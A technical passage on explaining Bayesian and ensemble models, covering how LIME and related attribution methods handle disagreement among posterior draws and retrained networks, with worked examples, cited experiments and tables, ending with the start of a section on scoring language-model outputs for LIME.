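A majority vote is another function. In the earlier example of hard labels, one word raised the mean probability of a class by 0.12. But at least two of the three draws vote against the class with or without the word, so the majority vote does not change and the word's coefficient is zero.

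In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) train several networks and return the label that most of them predict. They explain this prediction by averaging the gradients of the networks' scores for that label. The averaged gradient describes the networks' average score, which is not used to choose the label.

A theorem in the same paper shows that a classifier's labels put little constraint on the gradients of its score. For any two-class classifier that labels inputs by the sign of a score, and almost any other bounded, continuous function, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label but whose score has the other function's gradients everywhere except close to the class boundary. Black and colleagues construct it by adding a constant to the other function within each region to give it the right sign, which leaves the gradients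 unchanged.

The construction also affects LIME if the perturbed inputs all lie well inside one region, because an unpenalised intercept absorbs the constant. Two classifiers that assign identical labels could then get completely different explanations of their scores. If LIME explained the labels instead, the two explanations would be identical, but every coefficient would be zero within a single region.

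### What a coefficient of zero can hide

A feature with an effect of 0.4 in half of the posterior draws and −0.4 in the other half gets a coefficient of zero, the same as a feature that no draw uses.

Zero is the correct coefficient for a system that uses only the average. Removing the feature leaves that system's output unchanged, so a coefficient of 0.4 or −0.4 would be false.

An explanation of the posterior mean is wrong for a system that also uses the disagreement between draws. Suppose every draw outputs 0.5 when a feature is absent, but half output 0.9 and half output 0.1 when it is present. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the feature's coefficient is zero. But a hospital system that refers a case to a doctor when its draws disagree would refer it only when the feature is present.

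If more training data shifted the posterior so that 90% of draws had the positive effect, the first feature's coefficient would rise from zero to 0.32. Reweighting the same draws would leave the unused feature's coefficient at zero.

### Explaining the model or the world

*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for explaining a model. An auditor who wants to know how a climate model's temperature predictions depend on CO2 emissions, for example, should explain the deployed function. A scientist who wants to know how temperature itself depends on emissions would ideally explain the best possible model, which nobody has.

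For the scientist, there is a separate argument for explaining the posterior mean. Let $\beta$ be a feature's LIME coefficient for the unknown true function, and let $\bar\beta$ be its posterior mean. For any guess $c$,

$$\mathbb E[(\beta-c)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(\beta)+(\bar\beta-c)^2,$$

so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is $\bar\beta$. For ridge LIME, that is the coefficient LIME gives for the posterior mean prediction. The wrapper therefore provides the best single guess by this measure, as long as the posterior is right. But the best guess may be one that can't be true. In the example with effects of 0.4 and −0.4, it is zero, which is certain to be wrong by 0.4.

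Averaging many fitted models can still give a poor estimate of a feature's importance. Marx and colleagues generated data with three features, two of them highly correlated, and an outcome that depended only on the first. They fitted a linear model to each of 100 subsamples of the data and measured each feature's importance by its mean absolute Shapley value. The measured importance of the first feature was consistently too low across the fitted models. All the subsamples came from one dataset, so averaging the 100 results would not have removed an error they shared.

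### Explanations of retrained models

An explanation of the posterior mean can be the same on every run and still change when someone retrains the model. The LIME explanations of COMPAS risk scores described earlier were stable in this way, but they all explained one random forest. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a COMPAS defendant whom five models all rate as high-risk. The average agreement between the models' explanations is 0.38, and the paper defines high agreement as anything above 0.7.

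*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the randomness of building a model from the randomness of the explanation method. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared the two on the Wisconsin breast cancer data. Across 20 retrained neural networks, 87% of feature pairs changed their order of importance in more than 10% of comparisons. When they kept one network and repeated only KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, 11% of pairs did.

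Monte Carlo dropout captures only part of the variation between retrained models. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data, or the dropout masks used in training. They compared the explanations of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, the explanations generally agreed least about the most important features when the networks had different starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single trained network, so its average doesn't include the variation from different starting weights.

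Users can account for differences between training runs by training several networks and averaging. In 2021, Black and colleagues tested this with 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets. The networks differed either in their starting weights or in one training example. On German Credit, a small credit-risk dataset, 24 networks with different starting weights did not all agree on 57% of test cases. On the other datasets, the figure was between 4% and 10%.

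The explanations, which were gradients of the output, differed even more. On German Credit, two networks' lists of the five most important features for the same applicant overlapped by 27% on average, or just over one feature. On a dataset about epileptic seizures, the overlap was 12%, slightly less than the 14% overlap between one network's explanations of two randomly chosen cases.

A selective ensemble returns the most common label only if a statistical test finds that its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance, and abstains otherwise. At the 5% level used in the experiments, the chance that it returns a label other than the one most networks would predict is at most 5%. With two classes and ten networks, at least nine must agree. Five networks are never enough, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625, so the five-network ensembles abstained every time.

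Ensembles of ten or more networks never contradicted each other on any test case. The tradeoff was that ensembles of ten networks with different starting weights abstained on 29% of cases in German Credit and 3% to 6% in the other datasets. Averaging the gradients roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on the main measures.

In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. They compared ensembles that shared no networks. The table shows how often two such ensembles gave the same person the same top five features with the same signs. The explanations come from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

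| Dataset | Single networks | Four networks | Four networks plus variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German Credit | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Adult Income | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Default Credit | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 57% | 75% | 83% |

Ley and colleagues made the variants in the last column without further full training runs, by adding noise to the weights and by picking networks from paths of nearly constant loss that connect two trained networks. Larger ensembles also agreed more. With plain gradients, ordinary ensembles of 20 networks raised the median agreement on Give Me Some Credit from 50% to 95%.

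Neither study tested LIME, but LIME should benefit in the same way. If LIME keeps every feature, averaging $M$ independently trained models divides the variance of its coefficients across retrainings by $M$.

However, more agreement between explanations doesn't mean a better model. When Ley and colleagues increased the noise in the weights, the explanations could keep becoming more similar while test accuracy fell. In the extreme case, a model that gave every applicant the same output would have perfectly consistent explanations.

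### The attribution impossibility theorem

If retrained models disagree about which of two features matters more, no single ranking can be right for all of them. Caraker and colleagues built a theorem on this observation and checked the proof in Lean. They start from a number $\varphi_j(f)$, the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, and define three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
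- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model. (Elsewhere in this text, stability refers to repeated runs of LIME on one model.)
- It is *complete* if it places one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in the same correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

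Given two such features, $j$ and $k$, a complete ranking places one higher, say $j$. If the ranking is also stable, it places $j$ higher for every model. But some model gives more importance to $k$, and a ranking faithful to that model must place $k$ higher, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues present this as a choice of two properties out of three, and recommend giving up completeness by reporting ties. But by their own definition, a tie is not faithful to a model in which one of the features is more important. The contradiction doesn't depend on completeness, because faithfulness already puts $j$ above $k$ for the first model and $k$ above $j$ for the second. Ties resolve it only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may leave a pair unordered but never reverses the model's order. Their later results use a measure of this kind, which doesn't count a tie as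 an error.

How often the theorem matters depends on how often models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that models inevitably disagree when two correlated features play interchangeable roles and random training treats them alike. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between boosted-tree models. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that swapped in more than 10% of cases.

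However, correlation alone doesn't make the order of two features unstable. In a dataset of Lending Club loans, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never became unstable because age was about three times as important.

The theorem applies to LIME because the proof doesn't depend on how $\varphi_j(f)$ is calculated, so $\varphi_j(f)$ can be the absolute value of a LIME coefficient for one input. In the example review "clever, funny", "clever" had the larger coefficient in the first draw and "funny" in the third, so no single ranking of the two words is faithful to both draws.

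The same generality limits what the theorem establishes about LIME. A ranking is "faithful" here if it matches the importance scores, so it can be faithful to LIME's coefficients and still misdescribe the model, for example when LIME gives a zero coefficient to a feature that the model uses. The paper's formulas for how often rankings flip in boosted trees rely on further assumptions about how often the trees use each feature, so they don't automatically carry over to LIME. The experiments mainly use SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the effect.

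Most of the paper concerns global importance, averaged over many inputs, whereas LIME explains one input at a time. Caraker and colleagues argue that local rankings are at least as unstable on average, because averaging over inputs reduces the noise without changing the gap between two features. But the gap can differ between inputs. Suppose feature A has an importance of 0.4 and feature B has 0.1 for half of the inputs, and the values are swapped for the other half. Globally the features are tied at 0.25, so retraining can easily change their order. For each input, however, the gap is 0.3, so a small amount of noise would not change the order.

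The theorem also doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for one fixed function. The posterior mean prediction is such a function, so a user can rank its features like those of any deterministic model, apart from exact ties. The conflict arises only when the ranking must also be right for every draw or every retrained model.

### Averaging the explanations without deploying the average

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains $M$ models, calculates each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. The deployed model stays the same. Because DASH averages absolute values, opposite effects don't cancel.

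To keep the risk of reversing a pair of features below 5%, DASH needs about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. For the two measures of tumour size, that is about 120 models. In the experiment, the flip rate fell from 45% with one model to 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is weak evidence, because the study had only 50 models for this test. If an average of 50 uses each of them once, it is the same every time.

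*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, compared DASH with a single large boosted-tree model. As the correlation between features rose from 0 to 0.95, the large model's stability score fell from 0.955 to 0.927, while DASH's score stayed between 0.973 and 0.977.

Averaging more models makes the explanation more stable but less faithful to the deployed model. Suppose a signed LIME coefficient has a standard deviation of $\tau$ between independently trained models, and the deployed model is one of the $M$ averaged. The average then typically differs from the deployed model's own coefficient by $\tau\sqrt{1-1/M}$. With $\tau=0.05$, increasing $M$ from 2 to 25 raises this difference from 0.035 to 0.049 and lowers the average's standard deviation from 0.035 to 0.010.

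Caraker and colleagues accept this because DASH is meant to show what a type of model tends to learn from the data. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

An averaged explanation may not match any of the models behind it. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue, varying the penalty on large coefficients and the train-test split. The strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but relied on different genes. Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each averaged explanations over a range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. For 43 of them, the list mixed the two sets of genes more fully than any model they had fitted. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised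 models in 73 of 100 splits, but none of the 50 reports included it.

In a second test, Bensmail reconstructed a published study and refitted its model to 20 resamples of the patients. The model closest to the averaged list shared only 23 of the list's 50 genes, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 models.

These lists may be correct. If an explanation method is linear in the model, the averaged explanation correctly describes the averaged model. But the researchers never tested or used that model, so the accuracy they report doesn't apply to it.

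The distinction matters most when someone is entitled to a reason for a decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason depended on which model the lender used. Averaging the explanations gives each applicant a single reason, but if one model made the decision, that may not be the main reason for that model's decision. The lender could instead base decisions on the average score from the 25 models. For ridge LIME with all features kept, averaging the signed coefficients would then explain the score used for the decision, but the lender would have to run all 25 models for every applicant.

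## How can an explanation show disagreement among posterior draws?

A user can show where posterior draws disagree by explaining each draw separately and keeping all the explanations instead of averaging them. Ridge LIME needs almost no extra computation to do this when the draws are shared, and it returns one list of coefficients per draw. These lists form the explanation distribution, which keeps the opposite effects that averaging cancels. BayesLIME and BayLIME, two Bayesian versions of LIME, also report uncertainty in their coefficients, but this uncertainty is the surrogate's, not the black box's.

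Nobody can read a hundred lists of coefficients, so the user needs a summary. Suppose LIME explains 100 draws and gives four features these coefficients:

| Feature | Coefficients | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 in every draw | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 in half, −0.40 in half | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.80 in ten draws, 0 in the rest | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.80 |
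| D | 0 in every draw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean makes A and C look similar and doesn't distinguish B from D. The standard deviation separates both pairs, and the percentiles also show that C never lowers the output while B sometimes does. But no column shows whether C matters in the same draws in which B is negative. That requires analyzing several features together, for example with clustering or a covariance matrix.

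### KL-LIME

KL-LIME, the method that Peltola proposed in 2018, fits a separate surrogate to each draw. Its surrogate outputs a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. For the draw with weights $w_t$, the coefficients are

$$\hat\phi_t=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\bigl[p(y\mid z_i,w_t)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid z_i',\phi)\bigr]+\Omega(\phi).$$

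The user samples the draws, creates $N$ perturbed inputs, runs every draw on them, and solves this problem once per draw. KL-LIME uses no proximity weights because it samples the perturbed inputs from a distribution that already defines the neighbourhood.

For a two-class model that outputs $p$ where the surrogate outputs $q$, the divergence is $p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. It penalises errors near certainty more heavily than LIME's squared loss does. The loss is 0.08 if the surrogate outputs 0.40 instead of 0.60, but 0.19 if it outputs 0.79 instead of 0.99. For a regression model with constant noise, the divergence is proportional to the squared error, so KL-LIME fits its surrogate by least squares, as LIME does. The divergence can also be used for counts and censored data, for which squared error is a poor choice.

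The explanation distribution is the distribution of $\hat\phi_t$ over the draws. Peltola took this idea from variable selection in Bayesian regression, where statisticians project each draw of a large model onto a model with fewer variables. The user can report the mean and variance of each projected coefficient. But with a logistic surrogate, the mean coefficient may not describe the feature's effect on the posterior mean prediction, and can even have the opposite sign, as in the earlier example of averaging logits.

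To measure the fit, KL-LIME uses relative explanatory power:

$$1-\frac{\delta_G}{\delta_0}.$$

Here $\delta_G$ is the surrogates' average divergence over all draws and perturbed inputs, and $\delta_0$ is the same average for a null model, such as one with only an intercept. If $\delta_0$ is 0.20 and $\delta_G$ is 0.03, the explanatory power is 0.85. For regression with constant noise and a separate intercept for each draw, this is R-squared pooled over the draws. Pooling can hide a bad fit, because an explanatory power of about 0.85 could mean that the surrogates fit every draw fairly well, or that they fit 90% of the draws almost perfectly and the rest not at all. When the aim is to show disagreement, the badly fitted draws may be the interesting ones, so it is worth computing the score separately for each draw.

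Peltola used 100 dropout draws and 1,000 perturbed images to demonstrate KL-LIME on a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s and has a dropout rate of 0.2. KL-LIME made each perturbed image by picking a deletion probability at random and then turning each pixel white with that probability.

The network classified one image of an 8 as a 3. As the surrogate used more pixels, its explanatory power levelled off near 0.85, so even the most complex linear explanation did not capture all of the network's behaviour. In the mean explanation, the left side of the upper loop counted as evidence for an 8, as expected, since a 3 has no stroke there. The right-hand parts of the digit counted as evidence for a 3. The variance was largest on the left side of the upper loop, so the draws disagreed most about the strongest visible evidence for the correct answer. An ordinary explanation of the average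 would not have shown this disagreement. In the other example, the network mistook a 3 for an 8, apparently because the digit's lower left curve was unusually long.

These examples show that KL-LIME can produce readable results, but they cover only two images. Peltola did not compare the method with ordinary LIME or test it on a model whose important pixels were known. Explanatory power can't replace such a test, because it measures only how well the surrogates match the draws on perturbed images.

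### Percentile maps and clusters

Bykov and colleagues explain every posterior draw, then make one map from the 5th percentile of each pixel's relevance scores and another from the 95th. They call the 5th-percentile map the intersection, because a positive value means that the pixel is evidence for the class in at least 95% of draws. The 95th-percentile map is the union, since a pixel can have a high value there even if its relevance is high in only about 5% of draws. A further map, UAI+, shows how often each pixel's relevance is clearly positive across the draws.

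Neither percentile map describes a single draw. If half the draws rely on a cat's left eye and the other half on its right eye, the union map shows both eyes and the intersection map shows neither.

To test the maps, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that only the pixels of the digit were relevant to the label. They used three sources of draws:

- an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks,
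- a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior around one trained set of weights,
- a network with dropout.

They used a version of LRP to explain 100 draws for each of 10,000 images, then scored the maps in two ways. AUC, also used in the LIME-LLM tests, here measures how reliably a map ranks digit pixels above background pixels. Mass accuracy is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the digit. The table shows the results from the 2025 journal version, which match the original preprint's apart from rounding.

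| Map | Ensemble: AUC | Ensemble: mass | Laplace: AUC | Laplace: mass | Dropout: AUC | Dropout: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mean-weight network | – | – | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Average of draws | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 5th percentile | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
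| UAI+ | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

For all three sources of draws, the 95th percentile map has the higher AUC and the 5th percentile map has the higher mass accuracy. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union covers more of the digit, while the intersection covers little of it but rarely marks a wrong pixel.

The Laplace results are an exception to the second claim. The 5th percentile map's mass accuracy is 0.78, below the plain average map's 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.41 across images. A score of 1 on 78% of images and 0 on the rest would have almost exactly that standard deviation, so the map probably failed completely on about a fifth of the images, perhaps because it contained no positive pixels.

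The 5th percentile map's AUC of 0.16 means that digit pixels usually rank below background pixels. Leaving much of the digit blank would not explain this score, because digit pixels would then tie with the background and the AUC would be about 0.5 or higher. The score would be this low if relevance varied much more between draws on the digit than on the background, making the lowest values strongly negative on the digit. The highest values would then be strongly positive there, which could account for much of the 95th percentile map's high AUC. In that case, the AUCs partly measure where the draws vary, and a map of standard deviations might separate the digit from the background just as well.

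Bykov and colleagues also explained a dropout network that detects lung cancer in tissue images, and compared the maps with cancer cells that experts had marked. The AUC rose with the percentile, from 0.61 at the 5th to 0.72 at the 95th and 99th, compared with 0.66 for the average map. They suggest using high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is a serious error, and low percentiles for finding the most reliable evidence. No pathologists used the maps, so it isn't known whether the maps would help them.

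In another test, a network had learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark that appeared in many of the horse pictures. The watermark was prominent even in the 5th percentile map. This suggests that nearly all the draws relied on the watermark and that its prominence wasn't a quirk of one noisy explanation.

All of these tests used relevance scores from LRP and gradient methods, which can score every pixel, rather than from LIME, which scores patches. The percentiles are just as easy to compute for LIME coefficients, as long as every draw has the same patches, but the results in the table may not hold for LIME.

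Estimating extreme percentiles requires many draws. With 100 draws, the estimated 5th percentile depends on about five of the lowest values, and sampling error typically places it somewhere between the 3rd and 7th percentiles of the full posterior. Five draws, the default size of a deep ensemble, are too few to estimate the 5th percentile. Bykov and colleagues found that 100 draws were enough for stable results.

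Percentiles treat each feature separately, so they can't show which features the draws use together. To show this, Bykov and colleagues cluster similar explanations. They rescale each map, shrink it by averaging neighbouring pixels, and link it to the maps most similar to it. Spectral clustering then splits the linked maps into clusters. They choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links, because the eigenvalues jump in size after the last well-separated cluster. The average map of each cluster represents one way of making the prediction, and the cluster's size shows how common it is. For a dropout network and a picture of trousers, the method found seven clusters.

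The preprint presented such clusters as the network's main prediction strategies. The journal version doesn't assume that they correspond to separate peaks of the posterior. This caution is justified, because the last step, k-means clustering, divides even a smooth cloud of explanations into as many groups as the user requests. Rescaling each map before clustering also gives unresponsive draws too much influence, as it does with averages. For LIME, the user could skip both the rescaling and the shrinking, since ten or twenty coefficients are few enough to cluster directly.

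### When LIME recovers each draw's local coefficients

All these summaries depend on correct explanations of the individual draws. *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2026) proves that LIME can be exactly right under a strict condition.

Their networks attach an on-off switch to every weight and learn the probability that it is on. Like any network with ReLU units, each draw divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. Around almost any input $x$ there is therefore a small ball in which the draw's raw output is

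$$f_w(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d,$$

and the coefficients are the gradient of the output. Høyheim and colleagues prove that if all the perturbed inputs stay within that ball, LIME's coefficients approach $\beta$ as the number of perturbed inputs grows. Explaining many draws in this way gives a distribution for each coefficient, from which the user can calculate credible intervals.

The proof covers a version of LIME that uses the original numerical features and explains the raw output, such as the logit. Without a penalty, this version doesn't need a large number of samples. A linear function with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ perturbed inputs are enough to recover it exactly, unless they all lie in one hyperplane.

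Keeping the perturbed inputs within one region is hard because different draws have different regions, and inputs shared by 100 draws have to stay within one region of each draw. LIME's default sampling is not designed to do this. It covers the whole range of a table's features and greys out about half of an image's patches. For text, there may be no suitable ball, because a word is either present or absent.

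Suppose one feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and one posterior draw outputs $\max(0,x)$. With four bins, the draw's mean outputs are 0, 0, 2.5 and 7.5. LIME's limiting coefficient is again the mean output in the input's bin minus the mean output in the other bins. A second draw outputs $2\max(0,x)$.

| Input | Draw 1: true slope | Draw 1: LIME coefficient | Draw 2: true slope | Draw 2: LIME coefficient |
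|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $x=-1$ | 0 | −3.33 | 0 | −6.67 |

At $x=1$, the draws have different slopes, but LIME gives both a coefficient of zero. At $x=-1$, both draws are flat, but their LIME coefficients differ by a factor of two. That difference reflects a real disagreement about what happens when $x$ rises above zero. But someone who reads the coefficients as local slopes would wrongly conclude that the draws agree about the slope at $x=1$ and disagree about it at $x=-1$. Using more draws or more perturbed inputs would not correct this error.

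Sampling from a small ball around the input, as LEMON does, brings LIME closer to meeting the theorem's condition. A user who has access to the weights can skip LIME and calculate each draw's gradient directly, as Høyheim and colleagues recommend for their own networks.

Their credible intervals leave out uncertainty about the structure of the network. Before sampling, the method keeps only the weights whose switches are more likely on than off, so the draws differ in the values of those weights but not in which connections exist. The main coefficients come from the network with mean weights, so they may differ from the average of the draws' coefficients.

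### Dividing the predictive variance among features

A doctor who sees that a model's draws disagree about a patient may want to know which features cause the disagreement. Bley and colleagues answer this with the covariance matrix of the draws' explanations. The derivation is short. Let $R_{t,i}$ be the attribution of feature $i$ in draw $t$. If the attributions of each draw sum to its output, then

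$$\operatorname{Var}_t\bigl(f_t(x)\bigr)=\operatorname{Var}_t\Bigl(\sum_iR_{t,i}\Bigr)=\sum_i\sum_j\operatorname{Cov}_t(R_{t,i},R_{t,j}).$$

The entries of the matrix add up to the predictive variance. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one feature's attribution, and each of the other entries is the covariance between two features' attributions. A negative covariance means the two features' effects partly offset each other across the draws.

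This sum requires only that the attributions add up to the output, a property called conservation. Interpreting the individual entries requires the method to be linear. A draw's explanation minus the average explanation is then the explanation of the gap between that draw's prediction and the average prediction, so the matrix describes the features responsible for those gaps.

Ridge LIME is linear under the conditions given earlier, but it generally lacks conservation. Its intercept and coefficients sum to the surrogate's output for the original input, where every feature is present, which usually differs from the model's output. The entries of the full covariance matrix, including the intercept's row and column, therefore sum to the variance of the surrogates' outputs.

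The three draws for the review "clever, funny" show the difference. They all output 0.90 for the full review, and their outputs differ only when "clever" is the only word. The table also shows each draw's Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
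| Surrogate's output | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.0003 |
| LIME coefficient of "clever" | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.0024 |
| LIME coefficient of "funny" | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.0096 |
| Shapley value of "clever" | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.0054 |
| Shapley value of "funny" | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.0054 |

The draws agree completely about this review, so there is no predictive variance to explain. Yet the LIME coefficients vary, and even the full LIME matrix adds up to 0.0003 instead of zero.

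Exact Shapley values, like ridge LIME, are linear in the model, and they always sum to the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one. When the model is random, they are random too and are called stochastic Shapley values. Here the two words' values have a covariance of −0.0054, which appears twice in their covariance matrix, so the matrix's entries sum to exactly zero. In general, the entries sum to the variance of the difference between the full-input and empty-input outputs. This sum equals the predictive variance only if the empty-input output is the same in every draw, or if the user counts that output as an additional attribution.

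Even with conservation, the diagonal can mislead when read alone. Both Shapley variances are 0.0054 although the draws all give the same prediction, because the diagonal shows how differently they attribute that prediction to the features. A user who wants to know why a prediction is uncertain should first check that it is uncertain, by looking at the variance of the draws' outputs. With LIME, it also helps to compare this with the variance of the surrogates' outputs, since a large difference means that the matrix is decomposing the wrong total variance.

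Bley and colleagues nevertheless found that the diagonal alone worked best in practice. They trained ensembles of ten networks on seven regression datasets, took the 100 test inputs with the most uncertain predictions from each dataset, and removed features in order of their estimated contribution to the uncertainty. They repeated the test with ten dropout draws. The score is the area under the curve of the remaining uncertainty, so lower is better. The table shows averages over the seven datasets.

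| Method | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of LRP, including pairs | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Gradient times input applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated Gradients applied to the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |

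In a test that did not include LIME, the diagonal of the covariance matrix did better than explaining the variance directly, for both LRP and gradients. With the ensemble, however, sampled Shapley values scored best on one of the seven datasets. Bley and colleagues suggest that the feature pairs did worse because their contributions change as the test removes more features.

They also tested the method on ensembles with a deliberate gap in their training data. They trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities without eyeglasses, then explained the ensemble's uncertainty about people wearing them. The explanations highlighted the glasses, but much less so after the ensemble was trained on the missing pictures. The same happened with hats. This is good evidence that the method can find a real cause of uncertainty, although the test used the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen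 the most, which favours a clear result.

Pairs of features can also be informative. In an ensemble that predicted German electricity prices, high renewable production and low demand around midnight contributed strongly to the uncertainty as a pair. Bley and colleagues therefore suspected that the difference between demand and renewable production was a main cause. Over the whole month they examined, uncertainty was higher when that difference was small.

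### Tests of explanation uncertainty

The spread of an explanation across posterior draws usually has no correct value to compare it with. In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) therefore damage the model in two ways and test whether explanations from different draws disagree more, as they expect. In one check, they replace the network's weights with random values, layer by layer. In the other, they train the network on shuffled labels, so that it learns nothing that generalises.

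The checks were applied to LIME and to guided backpropagation, a gradient method, on California Housing, a dataset of house prices. Only ensembles passed consistently. With LIME, the ensemble's explanations varied more once randomisation began, and the variation stayed at about that level as more layers were randomised. Results were inconsistent for dropout and for Flipout, a type of Bayesian network whose explanations often varied less as more layers became random.

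The source of the draws may partly explain the inconsistent results. Flipout can use different sampled weights for each input in a batch, so one run of LIME may mix many draws instead of explaining one. The same can happen with standard dropout layers. The spread between runs is then a poor measure of the disagreement between draws. With an ensemble, LIME can explain each member separately. However, mixed draws can't be the whole explanation, because guided backpropagation, which needs no perturbed inputs, also gave inconsistent results.

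Failing the check doesn't prove that the uncertainty is wrong. Random weights can make a network respond less to every feature, which shrinks both the coefficients and their spread. Suppose a coefficient has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in the trained model, and a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 after the randomisation. The standard deviation has halved, but the coefficient, which was positive in nearly every draw, is now negative in many of them. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean would reveal this, although it becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero.

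Passing a randomisation test can also be weak evidence. In a separate experiment on small photographs, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye compared a dropout network trained on true labels with one trained on shuffled labels. They measured the similarity of the two networks' explanation maps, with 1 meaning identical. For Integrated Gradients, the similarity was 0.40 for the maps of the mean but 0.89 for the maps of the standard deviation. They count this as a pass, even though shuffling the labels hardly changed the pattern of uncertainty. The similarity score also doesn't show whether the uncertainty rose or fell. When they randomised the weights instead, an example map of the standard deviation became almost blank, which suggests that the uncertainty fell.

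Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, evaluated the diagonal of the covariance matrix with eight metrics, using a wine-quality dataset and images of handwritten digits. Besides removing features, they tested, among other things, whether the result stays the same with a different random seed and whether a controlled increase in the model's uncertainty also appears in the feature scores. Gradient-based methods consistently did better on these two tests than methods that perturb the input, as LIME does. DropConnect, which randomly removes individual weights instead of whole units, did better than dropout on most metrics. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough to judge such explanations.

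The two families differ partly because a new seed changes only the dropout masks for a gradient method, but also changes the perturbed inputs for LIME. Schiller and colleagues argue that the covariance method isn't valid for versions of LIME that rely on random sampling. Giving every draw the same perturbed inputs solves the sampling problem for ridge LIME, but not its lack of conservation. If each draw has its own perturbed inputs, sampling error makes the draws appear to disagree even when they are identical.

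## How is LIME applied to language models that sample their answers?

LIME needs a number for each altered prompt, but a language model returns text, which can change from run to run. A scoring function turns each answer into a number, and the choice of function determines what the explanation describes. Sampling noise disappears if the model answers immediately and the user can read its token probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning first, or the user sees only text, the user has to average the scores over several samples.

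### Turning text into a number

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls such a scoring function a scalarizer. Its MExGen framework has two kinds.

The *Log Prob* scalarizer doesn't generate any new text. It takes the original answer $y^o$, which has $\ell$ tokens, and computes how probable the model finds it after an altered prompt $x$:

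$$S(x)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y^o_t\mid y^o_{<t},x).$$

This requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. An interface that lists only the most probable tokens isn't enough, because deleting an important sentence can push the original tokens off the list. The missing values would then be the ones that show the largest effects.

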